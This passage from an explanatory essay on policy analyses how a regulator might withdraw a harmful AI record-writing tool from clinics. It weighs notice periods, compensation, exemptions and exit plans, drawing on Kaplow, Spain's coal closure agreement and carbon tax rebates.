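| Exemption that expires | The few users with no substitute | They renew it indefinitely, or others squeeze into the category | A single exempt user could cause a disaster |
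| Payment | People who lose income or have to buy a replacement | They inflate their losses | Payment need not delay a withdrawal, but money may not replace an essential service overnight |
| Technical help | Small organisations without computer staff | Advisers steer them towards their own products | The help would take weeks to arrive and users could not stop until it did |
| Substitute service | People who need the same function every day | Its supplier raises prices once users have no alternative | No safe substitute is ready |
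| Interim safeguard | Users and the people at risk, during the wait | The provider presents a temporary patch as a cure | The safeguard would fail too often to contain the harm |

These forms of relief differ in how much of the danger they leave in place. In *Transition Policy* (2003), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares them when each gives existing users the same amount of relief. If the product is harmful, he ranks payment highest because everyone stops using it at once. He ranks exemptions lower because existing users can continue, and delays lower still because new users may also start.

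The product should close to new customers on the first day of the notice period. Otherwise the provider could spend six months signing up clinics that will soon need relief too.

Exemptions protect existing interests and place the burden of a new rule only on newcomers, as Huber, another legal scholar, points out. Kaplow adds that existing firms can even end up better off than before the rule, because it keeps out competitors. Suppose a rule lets 50 clinics keep a tool that saves each doctor an hour a day, but bars any clinic that opens next year from buying it. The 50 clinics will have reason to defend both the exemption and the ban. Giving the exemption a fixed end date helps, and so does tightening it each year, for example by lowering the number of notes the clinics may write with the tool.

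The case for an exemption is stronger when users have already paid to meet an earlier rule. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* argues that adjusting to a new rule is costly, while the benefit is only what the new rule adds to the old one. Suppose last year's rule required a checking program that catches 80% of omissions, and a new program catches 90%. The older program costs $900 and the better one costs $1,000. A new clinic would pay only $100 more for the improvement, but a clinic that already has the older program would have to pay the full $1,000. It could make sense to require the better program only in new clinics, at least until the old programs need replacing.

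Officials can also apply part of a rule immediately. Kaplow thinks this is often better than delaying the whole rule, because the last part of a reform tends to bring the smallest benefit. For example, a regulator could immediately stop clinics from using the tool to record medicines and allergies, but let them keep using it for appointment summaries while they look for a replacement.

### Should 400 clinics get six months' notice?

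Suppose 400 small clinics use the record-writing tool. If the regulator withdraws it at once, each clinic will lose $2,000 a month for six months while it hires typists and retrains its doctors. The total loss is 400 × $2,000 × 6, or $4.8 million. Suppose also that six months' notice would prevent the whole loss, because the clinics could prepare while still using the tool.

Patients would remain at risk during the six-month notice period. Notice is worth giving only if the harm during that time is valued at less than $4.8 million, or $0.8 million a month.

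That figure compares six months' notice with none at all. Clinics may be able to do the most useful preparation early, in which case a shorter period could be better than either. Suppose two months' notice would avoid $3 million of the loss, and four months' notice $4.2 million. The table shows the net gain from each period, in millions of dollars, compared with immediate withdrawal:

| Continuing harm a month | Two months' notice | Four months' notice | Six months' notice | Best choice |
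|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | Six months |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Four months |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | Two months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.2 | Two months |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | −3.8 | −7.2 | None |

The regulator should give two months' notice, whether the figure is $0.7 million or $1 million a month. Six months' notice is better than none at the lower figure, but too long at the higher one.

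**Adding a safeguard.** Now suppose a receptionist asks every patient about allergies and writes down the answers. This prevents 75% of the harm and costs each clinic $300 a month, or $0.72 million for all 400 clinics over six months. Six months' notice is now worthwhile if

0.25 × 6h + 0.72 < 4.8

The limit rises from $0.8 million to $2.72 million a month. If the harm without the safeguard is $2 million a month, no notice period in the table is worth giving unless the safeguard is in place. With the safeguard, six months' notice saves $1.08 million compared with immediate withdrawal, and two months' notice saves about $1.8 million.

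Whether notice is worth giving depends on how well the safeguard works. If receptionists are too busy to ask everyone and prevent only 37.5% of the harm, six months' notice is justified only when the harm is below about $1.1 million a month. A regulator who gave that notice when the harm was $2 million a month would have made matters $3.4 million worse. The regulator should therefore check a sample of notes in the first few weeks and keep the power to end the notice period early.

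**Who bears the harm of delay.** These sums treat a clinic's lost income and a patient's injury as interchangeable. If harm runs at $0.7 million a month with no safeguard, six months' notice saves the clinics $4.8 million while patients bear $4.2 million of harm. The total loss is lower than with immediate withdrawal, but this is hard to call fair to the patients.

The regulator could instead withdraw the tool today and have the provider or the taxpayer cover the clinics' $4.8 million in costs. This would cost society $0.6 million more and spare the patients entirely. It would pass the tests of speed and burden, provided the clinics could buy what they needed. But if 400 clinics advertised for typists in the same week, the money might mainly raise typists' wages.

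### Spain's coal agreement

Spain closed coal mines in regions that had depended on them for generations. The Socialist Party, which came to power in June 2018, spent six weeks negotiating with unions and mining companies. In October the three sides agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019, and the government promised €250 million for the affected areas through 2027.

Miners over 48, or with at least 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and access to retraining. Other money went to new businesses, environmental restoration and local amenities. About 1,700 miners and subcontractors stood to lose their jobs, so the €250 million came to roughly €150,000 per job, although much of it was for the wider community.

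The government held to its deadline for closing the mines but let the people affected influence the terms. Union and employer representatives later told researchers that they had wanted the mines to close more slowly, but respected the minister's honesty about the date. A regulator could do the same with an AI system by setting the withdrawal date itself and negotiating over retraining, payments and replacements.

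Spain's national election in April 2019 made it possible to see how voters reacted. Researchers compared 108 municipalities in or near the mining areas with 416 others in the same three provinces. At earlier elections, support for the Socialists had moved in parallel in the two groups. In 2019 it rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. This is surprising because governments usually lose votes where people lose jobs.

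The extra gain was no larger in municipalities with a higher share of miners, so payments to individual miners probably do not explain most of it. It was larger in Asturias, where more mineworkers belonged to unions than in the other two provinces. Unions had held local meetings to explain the agreement, and their representatives publicly endorsed the party before the election. This suggests that trusted organisations helped persuade people, but Asturias differs from the other provinces in other ways.

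The comparison also cannot show how the mining areas would have voted if the government had closed the mines without an agreement. People voted only six months after the deal, before they could see whether it would work. The Elcano Royal Institute's paper reproduces official results up to 2023, including 1,300 trained workers and €203 million in grants for more than 200 municipal projects, but these figures do not show how many former miners found jobs as good as the ones they lost.

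Spain's coal companies had little bargaining power because their mines could not compete without subsidies, and EU rules let mines keep those subsidies only if they closed. A growing AI company would have much less reason to agree to discontinue its product. But its customers might accept the change if a medical association they trusted had helped negotiate the replacement.

### Rebates that people did not notice

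Evidence from carbon taxes is less encouraging about whether payments win political support. Canada began charging a federal carbon tax in several provinces in 2019 and returned the revenue to households there. About 80% of households received more than they paid. If people judged the policy by its effect on their own finances, support should have grown.

Canada's carbon rebate hardly increased support for carbon pricing. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In Ontario, which received the rebate, support ended within two percentage points of where it started. In Saskatchewan, it rose by five points, but only to 32%.

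Shortly after the rebates arrived, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly believed that they had received one. On average, respondents in Saskatchewan guessed that the rebate was Can$268, but the true average was Can$444. The government had paid the rebate through people's income tax returns, where it was easy to miss.

The researchers then tested whether information would help. They randomly chose half of 605 respondents in the two provinces and showed them a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate. Support did not change. The people who saw the figure became less likely to believe that the rebate covered what they paid in tax, and this effect was concentrated among Conservative voters. Canada stopped charging consumers the tax in 2025.

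Switzerland had paid carbon tax rebates for over a decade, as a discount on health insurance bills. In 2019 the discount was 5.35 francs a month, and 85% of survey respondents did not know about it. Showing people the amount modestly increased support for the existing tax, but not for even a slightly higher one. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

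Spain offered large, visible benefits to a few places, and trusted organisations explained them. The rebates were small sums hidden in paperwork, and in Canada the opposition was campaigning against the tax. Drivers in Milan, by contrast, had to apply for their compensation, so they knew they had received it. If a clinic loses its record-writing tool, it might barely notice a discount on next year's software bill, but it would certainly notice a trained typist who arrived the next morning.

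A rebate can be fair even if nobody notices it, because a poor household that gets back more than it pays is better off even if it says otherwise in a survey. These studies are evidence against using relief to win support, but not against using it to protect people.

### Does relief reward people for ignoring risks?

Kaplow makes the best-known objection to transition relief. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argues that uncertainty about government policy is like other business risks, which people usually manage better without government help.

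His later article compares a change in the law to a flood. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too many houses beside rivers, because they keep the benefits of living there and pass on part of the cost. Similarly, if it compensates firms whenever it bans a harmful product, they have less reason to investigate a product before investing in it. Partial compensation has the same effect on a smaller scale, because people ignore whatever part of the loss the government will cover.

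Suppose a clinic would lose $12,000 if the regulator withdrew its record-writing tool. For $3,000, it could train its staff in a fallback that would cut the loss to $2,000. If there is a 40% chance of withdrawal, the training saves the clinic $4,000 on average, so it is worth the cost. If the government promises to cover half of any loss, the training saves the clinic only $2,000 on average, so the clinic will not pay for it.

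The government can preserve clinics' incentive to prepare by setting a payment that doesn't depend on their actual losses. Kaplow notes that flood insurance can preserve people's incentives by paying according to how high the water rises, whatever the damage. The government could pay every clinic $6,000 after a withdrawal, whether or not it had prepared. A prepared clinic would still lose $10,000 less than an unprepared one, so preparing would again save an average of $4,000. The payment might still encourage clinics to adopt the tool, so it should go only to those that had it before the regulator gave a specific warning.

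Kaplow's main analysis assumes that relief doesn't change which rules a government adopts. But if dependence makes restrictions politically hard, that assumption may fail. Suppose relief makes objectors more willing to accept a withdrawal and raises its chance from 40% to 70%:

| Relief | Chance of withdrawal | Average saving from preparing | Worth paying $3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $4,000 | Yes |
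| Half of each clinic's actual loss | 40% | $2,000 | No |
| $6,000 for every clinic | 40% | $4,000 | Yes |
| Half of each clinic's actual loss | 70% | $3,500 | Yes |
| $6,000 for every clinic | 70% | $7,000 | Yes |

People have little reason to prepare for a rule they expect officials to abandon. Relief can therefore give clinics more reason to prepare if it convinces them that officials will go through with the withdrawal.

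The legal scholar Michael Trebilcock thinks governments can pass major reforms if they combine relief with a persuasive case for change. He points to the growth of environmental and safety regulation since the 1980s, often despite opposition from concentrated interests. An extract from his book, published in Policy Options (2014), stresses the value of relief for specific groups. Kaplow accepts that relief may reduce opposition, but warns that it can help bad reforms as well as good ones. Relief may also go to whoever has the most political influence. Companies that expect compensation for losing a privilege also have more reason to lobby for it.

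Another reply is that many people cannot foresee the risk. Kaplow acknowledges that people tend to underestimate flood risk, and suggests compulsory insurance priced to reflect it. The law could similarly require an AI provider to buy insurance that pays its customers if a regulator withdraws the product for safety reasons. A risky product would then cost more, so a clinic that could not test it would still have some sign of the risk. But one withdrawal could produce thousands of claims on the same day, so insurers might refuse to cover the most widely used systems.

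The objection also applies much more strongly to providers than to their customers. The company that built the record-writing tool could have checked the records for missing allergies, while a receptionist could not. Kaplow even argues that a new rule should sometimes apply to past harm, so that companies consider dangers the government has not yet discovered. A regulator could therefore help the clinics and make the provider pay.

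Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules*, defends a position between full relief and none, which aims to give people enough time and the abilities they need to adapt to the new conditions. For the clinics, this would mean paying for training and a move to new software, but not replacing their lost profits indefinitely. This is probably the best answer to Kaplow for small users, because it helps them leave the dangerous system without making it profitable to have stayed.

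### Keeping withdrawal possible

Users will need less relief if they have prepared for a restriction before anyone finds a fault in the system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or back in-house. The firm must test the plan and review it regularly.

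A bank's exit plan for an AI system might name a second supplier, the staff who would manage the move and the number of days it would take. But a plan written for a supplier's bankruptcy may not work for a safety restriction. The Act also requires contracts to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running, which doesn't help if the service is dangerous. If the regulator withdraws a whole class of systems, switching suppliers won't help either, so the bank also needs a plan for working without any AI of that kind.

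A clinic can't leave an AI supplier if it can't take its records along, so it should be able to export its notes, templates and corrections in a format that other programs can read. The only convincing test is to load a sample into a rival program and check that details such as allergies appear in the right place. Portability makes it easier to change suppliers, but it doesn't help doctors who have forgotten how to write notes unaided.

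A clinic could rehearse a restriction by switching its AI tool off for a day every few months and recording how many patients it saw, how much overtime staff worked and what the notes left out. This would show how much the clinic can do without the tool, which adoption surveys cannot. Staff might make the results look better by postponing difficult work until the next day, as some of the South Korean volunteers did when they gave up LLMs. Some rehearsals should therefore last a week and include the busiest day.

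*The enrichment paradox* estimates how much regular work without AI would help people keep their own abilities. It simulates 100 people who use a very capable AI, and measures their own ability on a scale from 0 to 1. With no required practice, their ability settles at 0.159. If they have to do 20% of their tasks without AI, it settles at 0.305, 92% higher.

This result comes from a model, and nobody has measured such an effect in a real workplace. Even with the practice, the simulated people end up with less than a third of full ability, and they need to do 40% of tasks without AI to get just above half. The researchers acknowledge that existing evidence supports the rates of forgetting they used, but not the model's prediction of a sudden collapse in skill.

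Practising without the system has some support outside the model. The US aviation regulator has recommended that airline pilots fly by hand more often. *The enrichment paradox* also cites an experiment in which students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than others in exams without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not score lower. Changing how the AI helps, rather than switching it off, may therefore preserve some skills.

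A full day a week without AI could lose more work than it saves. In the clinic example, doctors saw 40 patients a day before they adopted the record-writing tool and see 50 with it, but would at first see only 34 if they lost it. If weekly practice kept them at their old pace, they would lose 10 appointments each AI-free day, or about 500 a year. If they didn't practice and took ten weeks to climb steadily from 34 back to 40 after a withdrawal, they would lose about 150 appointments compared with their old pace. Judged by appointments alone, a weekly AI-free day would be worthwhile only if withdrawals came more than three times a year.

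Having doctors write their own notes for half a day a month would mean only about 60 fewer appointments a year. Nobody has tested whether this would preserve their skills equally well. If it did, it would break even at a 40% chance each year that the tool is withdrawn, and be worthwhile if the chance were higher. Doctors who still write some notes themselves may also be better at spotting what the tool leaves out.

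When a clinic decides how much to practise working without the tool, it leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If clinics can manage without the tool, a regulator can withdraw it with less disruption and less opposition, which protects patients at every clinic. Each clinic pays the full cost of its practice days but receives only a small part of that benefit, so it will probably practise too little unless the health service funds or requires them.
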